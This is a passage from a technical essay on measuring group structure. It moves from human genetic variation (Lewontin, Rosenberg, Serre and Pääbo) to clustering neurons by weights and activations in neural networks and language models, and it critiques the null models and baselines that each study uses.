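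Lewontin measured diversity by entropy, the average length of the shortest message needed to report an allele. Knowing a person's race would shorten this message by 6.3 per cent on average, and other measures of diversity give nearly the same result. Lewontin concluded that racial classification was of "virtually no genetic or taxonomic significance".

Later evidence supports the 85 per cent figure. *Diversity and its causes* (Shen and Feldman, 2022) cites a later analysis of 642,690 single-letter differences in DNA, which put 88.9 per cent of the variance within populations and 9.0 per cent among seven geographical regions. The division of the remainder is less stable. Novembre notes that the share between races varies with how researchers group the populations, and Lewontin wrote that the boundaries between races had to be arbitrary.

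In *Genetic Structure of Human Populations*, Rosenberg, Pritchard and colleagues (2002) studied 1,056 people from 52 populations at 377 loci. Differences within populations accounted for 93 to 95 per cent of the genetic variation, and differences between major groups for only 3 to 5 per cent. But when the researchers clustered the people without using information about their origins, they found six main clusters, five of which matched major geographic regions.

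Edwards (2003) explained in *Human genetic diversity* how both results could be true. In his example, an allele has a frequency of 30 per cent in one population and 70 per cent in another, so 84 per cent of the variance at that locus lies within populations. Guessing a person's population from one such locus is wrong 30 per cent of the time. With 100 such loci, people in the two populations carry an average of 30 and 70 of these alleles, with a standard deviation of 4.6, so counting them almost always identifies the population correctly.

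Edwards also showed that this doesn't depend on knowing the populations in advance. Two people from the same population match at 58 of the 100 loci on average, while two from different populations match at 42, with a standard deviation of about 5. A clustering algorithm can therefore recover the populations from the matches alone. He called it a fallacy to infer from variance at single loci that people cannot be classified.

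Scholars disagree about whether Lewontin committed this fallacy. Novembre, and Shen and Feldman, say he was asking how much a racial label tells us about a typical locus, and that visible traits are a misleading guide to the answer. Novembre cites an estimate that 91 per cent of the variance in skin colour lies between populations. Lewontin's figures support the claim that race predicts little about a typical locus. His phrase about taxonomic significance was broad enough to suggest that even many loci together cannot reveal ancestry, but his figures don't show this.

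Even if people can be classified reliably, there may be no boundaries between the classes. The clusters in *Genetic structure of human populations* came from STRUCTURE, a program that gives each person fractional membership in a number of clusters set by the researcher. Serre and Pääbo (2004), in *Evidence for Gradients of Human Genetic Diversity Within and Among Continents*, argued that such clusters could result from the choice of people. They compared two samples at the same 20 loci:

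- **Sampling by population:** the sample had 89 people from 15 populations. With two clusters, 83 per cent of them had at least 85 per cent of their membership in one cluster, and the clusters separated Africans from non-Africans.
- **Sampling by geography:** the sample had 90 people from 52 populations, chosen to match how people are spread around the world. Everyone had mixed membership, and the division between Africans and non-Africans disappeared.

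Serre and Pääbo then took up to five people from each population in the 2002 data, 261 in all, and assumed that allele frequencies in different clusters were uncorrelated. Most people belonged partly to several clusters, in proportions that changed gradually with longitude across Eurasia. But when they restored the original assumption of correlated frequencies, the same 261 people fell into continental clusters again. *Re-situations of scientific knowledge*, a case study of the dispute, points out that their reanalysis changed both the data and the model.

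Rosenberg, Mahajan and colleagues (2005) tested these choices separately in *Clines, Clusters, and the Effect of Study Design*. They ran STRUCTURE 367,220 times on subsets of 1,048 people and 993 loci, and scored each run from 0, where everyone belongs equally to all clusters, to 1, where everyone belongs to only one. With the other choices held fixed, sample size explained 51 per cent of the variation in this score on average, and the number of loci explained 45 per cent.

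How evenly the sample covered the globe explained less than 5 per cent of the variance. In 174 of 210 comparisons, more even samples gave stronger clustering, the opposite of what Serre and Pääbo had suggested. Whether the model assumed correlated allele frequencies across populations mattered, and Rosenberg and colleagues defend that assumption because human populations share ancestors.

To look for boundaries, they plotted F_ST between pairs of populations against the distance between them. They fitted

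F_ST = 0.0032 + 0.0049 × distance in thousands of kilometres + 0.0153 if the route crosses a barrier

The barriers are oceans, the Himalayas and the Sahara, and crossing one adds about as much genetic difference as travelling 3,100 km. Distance alone explains 69 per cent of the variation in F_ST, and adding the barriers raises this to 73 per cent. So most human variation in this analysis is gradual, with small jumps that a clustering program can detect when it has many loci. Rosenberg and colleagues add that their evidence does not support any particular concept of biological race.

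This is better evidence of boundaries than the between-group share or the clusters, because it compares pairs on opposite sides of a barrier with pairs equally far apart on the same side. But all their samples came from the same 53 populations, so an even sample couldn't include people from places the collection didn't cover. For instance, Serre and Pääbo found a break between East Asians and Native Americans where the collection had no native people from North America.

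### Neighbourhoods without groups

*Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions* (Godfrey-Smith, 2006) distinguishes two kinds of population, and the distinction also applies to gradients. In the first, organisms live in discrete groups and affect only members of their own group. In the second, there are no group boundaries and organisms affect their immediate neighbours, such as the four around each organism on a grid.

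His argument relies on transitivity. If A is in the same group as B, and B is in the same group as C, then A must be in the same group as C. Being neighbours isn't transitive, because A and C may both be next to B without being next to each other. If we count organisms as members of one group whenever a chain of neighbours connects them, the whole grid becomes a single group. If we instead treat each organism and its four neighbours as a group, there are as many groups as organisms, and each organism belongs to five of them.

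Biologists often explain altruism by saying that groups of altruists do better than other groups. Godfrey-Smith objects to using this explanation for a grid where individuals interact only with their neighbors, since it has no groups to compete. Altruism can still evolve there, provided altruists tend to be next to other altruists. He allows that groups with some overlap may be close enough to a partition for the explanation to apply.

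The same applies to activations. Calculating the between-group share requires dividing the data into groups. If the data form a continuum, the researcher has to choose the boundaries, and a high share will partly reflect how finely they divided the continuum.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a related point about cultures in *Cultural Network Structure*. He thinks cultural evolution needs enough variety for selection to work on. But he doubts that we can measure variety by counting cultures, because cultural behaviours cluster at many scales, whereas organisms cluster at one clear scale, that of species. He proposes measuring the network of who interacts with whom and who copies whom, including its modularity, which is roughly how many more ties there are within clusters than between them. Each kind of behaviour may have its own network.

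This avoids having to decide how many cultures exist, but someone still has to choose the clusters before counting the ties within them. Plotting difference against distance, as Rosenberg and colleagues did, comes closer to describing structure without drawing boundaries first. A researcher could similarly use prompts that change gradually from one topic to another and check whether the activations change steadily or jump.

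### Applying variance shares to a network

A between-group share is most useful when the groups come from outside the activations. If a researcher assigns 20 roles to a model and records many responses for each, the role labels determine the groups, so the result does not depend on a distance cut-off or minimum cluster size. We can interpret the share as the fraction of squared error that we would remove by predicting each response's activations from the average for its role instead of the overall average.

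The result still depends on which groups the researcher includes. Suppose two groups have means of 0 and 1 on some measurement, with a standard deviation of 1 within each. The between-group share is 20 per cent. Adding a third group of the same size with a mean of 10 raises it to 95 per cent, although the first two groups are no easier to tell apart. A list of roles that includes a few bizarre characters could produce a high share in the same way.

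F_ST can also be misleadingly low. *Human Genetic Diversity and the Nonexistence of Biological Races* reports that F_ST for eight human groups was 0.119, and that adding chimpanzees raised it only to 0.183. This is partly because F_ST cannot be high when each group is diverse. If two groups each have five equally common alleles and share none of them, two copies of the gene differ 80 per cent of the time when drawn from the same group and 90 per cent of the time when drawn from the pooled population. F_ST is then only 0.11, even though a single copy is enough to identify the group.

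The share also depends on how the measurements are scaled. If we add one measurement with a standard deviation of 10 and no group difference to the example with 100 measurements, the share falls from 5.9 to 3.0 per cent. The best classifier gives no weight to the new measurement and performs as well as before. Converting every unit to z-scores prevents one unit from dominating, but it gives units that carry no information about the groups the same weight as the others.

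Averaging, by contrast, raises the share. If we replace the members in that example with averages of 100 members from the same group, the variance within groups falls to a hundredth and the share rises from 5.9 to 86 per cent. A high share among averaged activations therefore doesn't mean that single responses or tokens fall into distinct groups.

The result can also depend on the layer. In *Intraclass clustering*, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021) trained more than 500 image classifiers and measured how much activations varied within a class relative to the whole data set. In networks trained to recognise 20 broad classes, such as flowers, this ratio tended to rise from layer to layer and then fell sharply in the second-to-last layer. They suspect that the network packs each class into a tight cluster there to prepare for the final classification.

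Measuring only that layer would suggest that the classes have little internal structure. But measures comparing subclasses within a class, such as roses with other flowers, did not show the same drop, even though the networks were trained without subclass labels. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer also found that networks with more variation within classes tended to do better on new images, so a higher between-class share does not necessarily mean a better network.

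As with the split bell curve, the share is inflated if we find the groups by clustering the same activations. Inflation can account for much of even a small share. Cutting a perfectly round, normally distributed cloud in 100 dimensions in half gives a share of only 0.6 per cent, but an elongated cloud can give several per cent, like the 4.3 per cent in the earlier comparison. A suitable baseline is therefore a single cloud with the same covariance as the data.

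Lewontin noticed a version of this problem in racial classification. If people define groups by skin colour and then measure how much the groups differ in skin colour, they will overestimate how much the groups differ in general. His solution was to measure other characteristics. Researchers can do the same with neurons by grouping them by their activations on one set of texts, then computing the between-group share on a different set. The share will fall to about the level expected by chance if the groups came from noise, but it will stay high if the neurons vary along a real continuum, even with no gap between the groups.

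## Neurons grouped by their connections and compared with shuffled networks

A share of variance needs a baseline, and the clearest baseline for groups of neurons comes from research that clusters weights instead of activations. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one neuron's activation affects a neuron in the next layer. Weights stay fixed after training, so researchers can cluster them without running the network. They can then shuffle the weights and cluster the shuffled network in the same way to see how much grouping appears by chance. Groups found from weights may differ from groups of neurons that are active together, because connected neurons can respond to different inputs.

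### The normalized cut

To cluster a network by its weights, we first treat it as a graph with a link between every pair of connected neurons. The strength of a link is the absolute value of the weight, and a neuron's degree is the total strength of its links. The normalized cut, or n-cut, measures how much of this strength runs between clusters:

n-cut = sum over all clusters of (strength of the links leaving the cluster ÷ total degree of its members)

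Suppose four neurons, a, b, c and d, form a chain, with links of weight 3 between a and b, 1 between b and c, and 3 between c and d. Their degrees are 3, 4, 4 and 3. If the clusters are {a, b} and {c, d}, only the link of weight 1 runs between them. Each cluster has a total degree of 7, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7. If the clusters are {a, c} and {b, d}, all three links run between them, and the n-cut is 7/7 + 7/7 = 2. Separating a from the other three gives 3/3 + 3/11, or about 1.27, so the measure penalises cutting off a single neuron unless it has almost no links to the rest.

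Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters, k, gives the average share of a cluster's link strength that goes to other clusters. In the example, this is one seventh for the good partition and 100 per cent for the bad one. If we assign the neurons of a large network to k equal clusters at random, each link has about a 1 in k chance of staying inside a cluster, so the n-cut is about k − 1.

### Trained networks and their shuffles

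In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) used spectral clustering to divide image classifiers into 12 clusters with a low n-cut. They call a network with a low n-cut absolutely clusterable. To measure relative clusterability, they shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the shuffled network, and repeated this 50 times. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffled networks, the p-value is just under 0.02.

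Many of their experiments used small MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They tested pruning, which here set 90 per cent of the weights to zero; dropout, which switches off random neurons during training; and L1 and L2 regularisation, which penalise large weights in different ways. The table gives averages over five MNIST networks in each condition.

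| Training | N-cut, trained | N-cut, shuffled | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| Pruning only | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning and L1 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Pruning and L2 | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

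Before training, the n-cuts were between 10.2 and 10.4. Pruning lowered them considerably, but it also lowered the shuffled networks' n-cuts, because a network with fewer links is easier to divide even if the links are random. Dropout widened the difference between trained and shuffled networks.

The L1 networks show why the comparison matters. Without pruning, they had the lowest n-cut of any condition, but their shuffled versions had a much lower one. Filan and colleagues note that any unevenness in the weights can produce clusters, and L1 regularisation makes weights very uneven. A researcher who looked only at the trained networks would have attributed the clusters to training, even though the same weights form stronger clusters when shuffled.

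Where training did produce clusters, they were still far from separate. In networks trained with pruning and dropout, about 70 per cent of the average cluster's total connection strength was in links to neurons outside it, compared with 77 per cent in the shuffled networks.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which the 2021 paper superseded, used 4 clusters and compared each pruned network with 320 shuffles. It also covered CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The number of networks with a lower n-cut than all 320 shuffles depended heavily on the dataset:

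| Dataset | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout had a higher n-cut than all of their shuffles. The paper describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic", and its measurements support this. Digit networks trained without dropout had an average n-cut of 2.00, compared with 2.04 for their shuffles, so in both cases about half of the average cluster's link strength went to neurons outside it.

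Filan and colleagues found similar results with 4, 7 and 10 clusters, but with 2 clusters none of 40 pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled versions. A likely reason is that the best way to cut such a network in two is to separate the early layers from the late ones. Shuffling within layers doesn't change the total strength of each layer's connections, so this division has the same n-cut before and after shuffling.

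### Larger image classifiers

The results were worse for convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image. Filan and colleagues treated each channel, the output of one set of filters, as a neuron. They trained 50 networks of a mid-sized design called VGG on CIFAR-10, and only 10 had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled versions. Nine of those 10 had both dropout and pruning. Networks without dropout, pruning or any other regularisation had an average n-cut of 8.19, compared with 3.82 for their shuffled versions.

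Six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, all did better. Each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles, but this ranking is a poor measure of the size of the difference. ResNet-50's n-cut was only 1.4 per cent below the average of its shuffles, but the shuffles varied so little that this was a gap of about 60 standard deviations. ResNet-18's n-cut was 7 per cent below the average of its shuffles, but that was only about 2 standard deviations because its shuffles varied much more.

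Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut of the six networks, at 2.91. Filan and colleagues attribute this to its modular architecture, which its designers chose before training. Shuffling preserves the architecture, so the shuffled versions had an average n-cut almost as low, at 2.94.

### Why clusters appear

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things. To test this, they trained networks on images of two digits side by side. In one version, both digits were the same and the network had to name that digit. In the other, the digits were chosen independently and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it would benefit from processing each half of the image separately before combining the results.

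After pruning, networks trained on the sums had n-cuts 8 per cent below those of their shuffles, compared with 1 per cent for the networks that named the repeated digit. This supports the hypothesis, but the same experiment with clothing gave 4.5 and 4.0 per cent, almost no difference. Another test mixed digits with pictures of vertical lines that the network had to count. If separate parts of the network handled the two kinds of picture, its n-cut should have been lower than when it learned either task alone, but it was between the n-cuts for the single tasks.

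Clusters also appeared when there was nothing meaningful to learn. Filan and colleagues trained ten networks without dropout on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels. All ten memorised the labels, and after pruning, all had lower n-cuts than their shuffles. The averages, 8.75 for the trained networks and 9.15 for the shuffles, are close to those for real digits. With 60,000 random images, too many to memorise, none of 20 networks passed the test. Learning therefore seems to produce clusters, but they need not match categories a person would recognise.

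Researchers can also create clusters deliberately. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags before training, strengthened the links between neurons with the same tag, and weakened the rest. After training and pruning, the digit networks had an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 9.20 for their shuffled versions, and were about as accurate as usual. Their n-cut was much lower than that of any digit network in the first table, although the tags had no function when they were assigned. The method worked much less well for convolutional networks.

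### What shuffling leaves open

Shuffling the weights within a layer preserves the number of neurons, the proportion of zero weights and the distribution of weight values. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than the shuffled ones, the difference must come from where training placed the weights. Filan and colleagues also shuffled only the non-zero weights, which kept the same neurons connected. In the pruned networks they examined, this produced lower n-cuts than shuffling all the weights, but the trained networks had lower n-cuts still. Both the pattern of connections and their strengths therefore contributed to the clusters.

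Neither kind of shuffle preserves each neuron's degree. For instance, pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are nearly always blank, so a pruned network may keep only weak links to them, but shuffling gives them links as strong as any others. Part of any difference in n-cut might therefore arise because some neurons have stronger links overall, rather than because the neurons form groups.

Neuroscientists use stricter shuffles. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), a study of the wiring of a fly larva's brain, swaps connections while preserving the number of incoming and outgoing connections of every neuron. A stricter version also preserves the number of connections between each pair of 18 cell classes. If the real brain still differs from copies rewired in this stricter way, neither the connection counts of individual neurons nor those between cell classes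 can explain the difference. The same test on an artificial network would show whether its clusters reflect more than the presence of a few highly connected neurons.

Shuffles of this kind cannot establish that the clusters have natural boundaries. For example, 1,200 neurons could form a ring, each linked with equal strength to the ten nearest on either side. Cutting the ring into 12 equal arcs gives an n-cut of only 0.66, because most links stay within an arc. If we rewire the links at random, even the best partition has an n-cut above 5. The ring therefore passes the relative test easily, although it has no gaps and we could rotate all the cuts without changing the n-cut.

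Some of the networks that Filan and colleagues trained with L2 regularisation had misleadingly good n-cuts, close to zero, apparently because a few small groups of neurons had almost no links to the rest. Putting each of these groups in its own cluster, and all the other neurons in one large cluster, gives an n-cut near zero even if most of the network can't be divided. The researchers retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero.

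They had good reason to distrust such scores, but they discarded networks based on the result they were studying. This doesn't seem to favour their main claim, since it removes the networks that the measure rates as most clusterable. If shuffled networks with the same defect stayed in the comparison, retraining would also have made the relative test harder to pass. But discarding networks this way makes the L2 averages hard to interpret. Setting a minimum cluster size in advance for both trained and shuffled networks would have dealt with the fragments without selecting networks by their scores.

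### Training a network to have separate clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, 2025) used a simpler measure on one layer of weights at a time. They split the neurons on each side of the layer into k groups and paired each input group with an output group. Clusterability is the sum of the squared weights within these pairs divided by the sum of all squared weights, so a score of 1 means that different pairs do not interact.

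They conclude that ordinary networks form "highly enmeshed" clusters. With 2 clusters, a CIFAR-10 classifier scored 0.6, where a random division into equal groups would average 0.5. The results for Pythia-70m, a small language model, were no better until the researchers trained it to separate its clusters:

| Clusters | Chance level (1/k) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
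| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

With 4, 6 or 8 clusters, the spectral algorithm did slightly worse than an average random division would. The score of 0.60 for 2 clusters is above the 1/k chance level of 0.50, but that level assumes clusters of equal size. If one cluster contains 72 per cent of the neurons on each side of the layer and the other 28 per cent, a random division averages 0.72² + 0.28², which is also 0.60. Clustering shuffled weights would give a fairer baseline, because it would account for unequal sizes and for the algorithm's search for a good partition. That baseline would probably be higher than 1/k, which would strengthen the conclusion that the clusters are enmeshed.

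Golechha and colleagues separated the clusters by adding a term to the training objective that rewards high clusterability. They divided the neurons into equal blocks because starting from spectral clusters gave no lasting advantage. After two passes through a set of Wikipedia articles, at least 94 per cent of Pythia's squared weights were inside the blocks.

Training with the extra term did not make the blocks more specialised. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, some blocks handled particular categories such as ships or trucks, but so did some blocks in a network trained without the term. In the language model Gemma, fine-tuned on chemistry questions, the blocks were hardly specialised with or without the term, and the model performed worse with it.

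Separation did lead to smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues repeatedly removed connections that did not help a CIFAR-10 classifier recognise a given category, and called what remained the circuit for that category. Circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61 per cent more parameters than those in the separated network. By their count, links between clusters make up only 0.37 per cent of the network's parameters, so losing them cannot explain the difference.

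A researcher tracing one computation would have less to examine in such a network. But the clusters themselves "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". This conclusion is less optimistic than the title of an earlier paper by Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*.

### Null models for language models

Shuffling is harder to apply to a whole transformer, because most of its components communicate through the residual stream instead of direct links. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measures how well the directions one component writes to match those a later component reads from. If W is the writer's matrix of weights and R the reader's, their coupling is

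C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Wang's null model gives one component a random rotation. This preserves how its strength is divided among its directions but destroys any match with the other component. For a residual stream with d dimensions, the average of C² under random rotation is exactly 1/d, so Wang can calculate the chance level without any simulations.

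Wang mapped seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families. Between 70 and 89 per cent of pairs of attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, matched either much better or much worse than chance. Pairs in a randomly initialised model matched at the chance level.

Wang also sorts the heads into communities and tests one of them by ablation. However, the rotation test applies only to pairs of heads, not to communities. If most heads use the same few directions in the residual stream, most pairs will match better than chance even if the heads don't form separate groups. The equivalent of Filan and colleagues' test would be to rotate all the components at random, sort the heads again, and see whether the real communities are better separated than the ones found after rotation.

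*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) describes a new kind of language model and reports that structure with "positive modularity" appears in the model's weights during training. Modularity compares the number of links within groups with the number expected by chance, given how many links each neuron has. But an algorithm that searches for the best partition will usually find positive modularity even in a random network, so a positive value alone is weak evidence of modules.

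Several recent studies use simpler baselines. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) groups units with correlated activations and compares these groups with 100 random partitions of the same sizes. It measures how well the groups summarise the effect of small changes in a layer's input on its output. This is fairer than comparing correlations, because the groups were defined by their correlations and would easily beat random partitions on them. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) studies the role of a chosen set of neurons in handling rare tokens and compares the set with 100 random sets of the same size.

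*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) shuffles labels rather than weights. It examines which neurons 46 tasks share and randomly reassigns the tasks to four cognitive domains 10,000 times. Tasks from the same domain shared more neurons than tasks from different domains, even after the study accounted for similarity in meaning. This is evidence that the neurons reflect those four domains, though the test doesn't show whether other divisions would fit as well.

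All tests that shuffle weights between neurons also assume that individual neurons are the right units to group. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looks for separate parts of a language model's activations that deal with syntax and with meaning. The two main selectivity scores were 0.33 and 0.16 when each part had to consist of whole neurons, and rose to 0.85 and 0.67 when the parts could consist of any perpendicular directions.

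More freedom in choosing directions makes a separation easier to find, but the study reduces this problem by choosing the directions on one set of sentences and testing them on another. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how much of the increase comes from this freedom. If most of the increase remains after accounting for that, a network could fail the shuffling test and still contain modules spread across many neurons.

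## Neurons and learned features grouped in language models

Researchers who want groups of neurons with a shared function usually start from activity instead of weights.

### Units sorted by the tasks they serve

In 2019, neuroscientists trained small recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each time step, on 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments. The tasks included responding towards a stimulus, responding away from it, comparing two stimuli, and remembering a stimulus during a delay. An extra input indicated which task to perform.

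The researchers then measured how much each unit's activity varied across stimuli in each task. They ran the network on many stimuli with the noise switched off, calculated the variance across stimuli at each moment, and averaged it over time. A unit that responds identically to every stimulus in a task scores zero for that task, however active it is. They divided each unit's 20 scores by its highest score and ran k-means on the resulting profiles.

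To choose the number of clusters, they tried every value from 2 to 30 and kept the one with the highest silhouette score. A typical network of 256 units gave about 15 clusters. Silencing one of these clusters mainly impaired performance on tasks that required a response away from the stimulus, so at least some clusters had a distinct function.

This procedure can't show that a network has no clusters, because a silhouette score requires at least two. The researchers trained 256 networks of different designs and found between 2 and 30 clusters, the full range they allowed. The number depended mostly on the activation function, which converts a unit's total input into its output. More than 80 per cent of networks whose activation function keeps rising had more than five clusters. About 80 per cent of those whose function levels off had two, the minimum, so they could have two real groups or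 none.

The researchers tested unit selectivity against a null model in which they rotated the activity at random, which preserves its overall geometry but mixes the units together. The real units had a clearly different pattern of selectivity for one task over another than the rotated ones, which is evidence that single units specialise. The researchers did not use rotated networks to check the number of clusters. Units had more mixed roles when the network learned the tasks one after another than when it learned them all together.

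*Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (2026) still trains networks on this set of tasks. Other work has looked for shared patterns of activity instead of groups of units. *Multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2022) describes networks that reuse the same patterns of change over time in different tasks. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* reports that the same subspaces of activity in the brain serve several tasks. If each unit contributes to several such subspaces, clustering the units may not reveal them. *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* (Johnston and Fusi) notes that researchers have argued both for and against specialisation in single neurons.

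### Modules that pair neurons with texts

The modules that Yu and colleagues look for in language models don't require anyone to decide in advance what the tasks are. They start from a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each text, where each entry measures how active the neuron is on that text. Each module is a block of this table, and its size is the number of neurons multiplied by the number of texts. For K modules, the score to maximise is L = ξ × B, where

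ξ = sum of the entries inside the blocks ÷ number of entries inside the blocks

B = K ÷ (1/size of block 1 + … + 1/size of block K)

The first term increases with activation within modules. The second, B, is the harmonic mean of the block sizes, which falls sharply if even one block is small. Suppose we divide 100 neurons and 100 texts into two modules. If each module has 50 neurons and 50 texts, B is 2,500. If one has 90 of each and the other has 10 of each, B is only 198, so the average activation within modules would have to be almost 13 times as high to compensate. A difference that large is unlikely, because in the tests on real models, the average activation within the modules found was always between 0.4 and 1.2. The method would therefore probably choose the wrong partition for a model with one large module and one small one.

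Yu and colleagues added the balance term because maximising activation alone can produce one very large module and many tiny ones. This is a sensible way to avoid trivial answers, but it also means the modules' similar sizes are not a discovery about the model.

Their algorithm, IterD, starts from a simple clustering such as k-means. Holding the texts fixed, it moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest score. It then does the same for the texts with the neurons fixed, and alternates until a full round moves nothing. No move lowers the score, but the search can stop at a partition that no single move improves even though a better one exists.

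The researchers applied this to three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using texts from seven categories, including coding, translation and ethics. As expected, IterD reached a higher L than five standard clustering algorithms for every model and number of modules, since the other algorithms don't try to maximise L.

A more informative test used the average activation of each module on a text to predict the text's category with a linear classifier. These are the results for the largest model:

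| Modules | Activation within modules (ξ) | Balance (B), millions | Accuracy with IterD | Accuracy with k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 145.2 | 60.0% | 51.2% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 35.9 | 75.4% | 70.7% |
| 15 | 0.87 | 15.9 | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| 20 | 1.01 | 8.9 | 81.8% | 79.3% |

Guessing among seven equally common categories would be right 14 per cent of the time, so the modules carry a lot of information about the topic. But k-means does almost as well with 15 or 20 modules. Running the same test on random groups of neurons would show how much of the accuracy comes from the grouping rather than from giving the classifier 20 numbers per text.

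The balance column shows how strongly the objective shaped the result. If all blocks are the same size, B is proportional to 1/K², so it should fall by a factor of 16 when the number of modules rises from 5 to 20. It fell by about that much in all three models, which suggests that the blocks were nearly equal in size however many the researchers requested.

The paper compares IterD with other algorithms but not with a null model. Shuffling each neuron's activations independently would be too easy a test, because it would destroy every correlation between neurons. Artificial data with the same correlations but no gaps between clusters would be a harder test, because IterD would still return K balanced modules.

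Other findings are also compatible with a continuum. The researchers used a language model to summarise the texts that activated each module most strongly, and labelled the modules from these summaries. When they asked for 20 modules instead of ten, a general writing module became separate modules for creative, formal and professional writing. They see this as a hierarchy of functions, but dividing a continuum more finely can also produce more specific topics.

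The groups differ in how they are distributed across layers. In the 3-billion-parameter model, an information retrieval module was mostly in the lower layers, while a module for mathematics and code extended into deeper ones. The algorithm did not impose this difference, because its objective doesn't use layers.

### Coalitions based on synergy

*Hedonic Neurons* (Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues, 2025) groups neurons by how their effects combine, because neurons that work together need not be active on the same inputs. The researchers fine-tuned three language models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, to score passages for a search engine. In one task, the score was the passage's relevance to a query, and in another it was the share of the query's words that appeared in the passage. They fine-tuned only the MLPs in layers 7 to 14, and could undo the effect on a neuron by restoring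 its original weights.

Consider three pairs of neurons, with invented numbers for how much the model's score falls when we remove one or both:

| Pair | Without A | Without B | Without both | Joint loss minus the two separate losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent effects | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Either neuron is enough | 0 | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| Both neurons are necessary | 5 | 5 | 5 | −5 |

The two neurons in each pair could be active on exactly the same texts, so correlation could not distinguish the pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues call a pair synergistic if removing both neurons does more harm than the two separate removals added together. By this definition, the second pair is synergistic and the third is not. But they also say that synergistic neurons produce information that neither could produce alone, which fits the third pair better.

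Their formulas do not resolve this, because the formula for forming groups and the formula for evaluating them have opposite signs. One sign is probably a misprint. Without a correction, we can't be sure whether the groups consist of neurons that depend on each other or neurons that can replace each other.

The researchers use these measurements to group neurons with a hedonic game, a model from economics in which each player's payoff depends only on who else is in its group. A neuron's payoff is its average synergy with its three best partners in the group. A partition is stable if no set of neurons could all get higher payoffs by forming a new group.

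Checking every possible group is infeasible, so the algorithm samples groups of two to ten neurons. For each neuron, it finds the best sampled group that contains it and draws arrows from the neuron to its three best partners in that group. It then looks for a set of neurons that can all reach one another along the arrows, with no arrows leading out of the set. This set becomes a coalition, and the algorithm removes it and repeats the process with the remaining neurons.

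A theorem guarantees that the partition is probably close to stable if the algorithm draws enough samples. The number required grows with the square of the number of neurons, and for a layer with 14,000 neurons that square is about 200 million. The researchers drew 800,000 samples, so the guarantee probably does not cover their results.

The algorithm has no preset number of coalitions and no balance term. A typical layer had about 500 coalitions with more than one member, including about 100 pairs and one coalition of more than 150 neurons. In principle, the algorithm can leave neurons on their own. But it draws arrows to a neuron's best available partners even if the synergy is weak, so it would probably return coalitions from random numbers too. Long chains of arrows can also group neurons that have little direct synergy.

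Chowdhury and colleagues compared the coalitions with random groups of the same sizes, which had an average synergy close to zero. Groups formed by k-means or hierarchical clustering of activations had negative synergy in all nine combinations of model and task. For LLaMA on the query-word task, the averages were −0.23 for k-means and 0.12 for the coalitions. The coalitions' advantage is unsurprising, since the algorithm selected them for synergy. The k-means result is more informative because it shows that neurons with similar activations combined differently from neurons picked at random.

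The researchers also tested the coalitions on new search queries. Removing one coalition from LLaMA reduced its ranking quality by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.03 for a k-means group and 0.02 for a random one. Fine-tuning had raised ranking quality from 0.18 to 0.75, so one coalition would account for about a quarter of the improvement. Such a large effect is hard to accept as typical, since each layer has hundreds of coalitions. Knowing the full range of effects and the sizes of the coalitions responsible would make the result easier to interpret.

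### Directions of SAE features

Researchers can cluster the directions of SAE features without running the language model. *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, an informal post by Team Steer, did this using cosine distance for every layer of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B.

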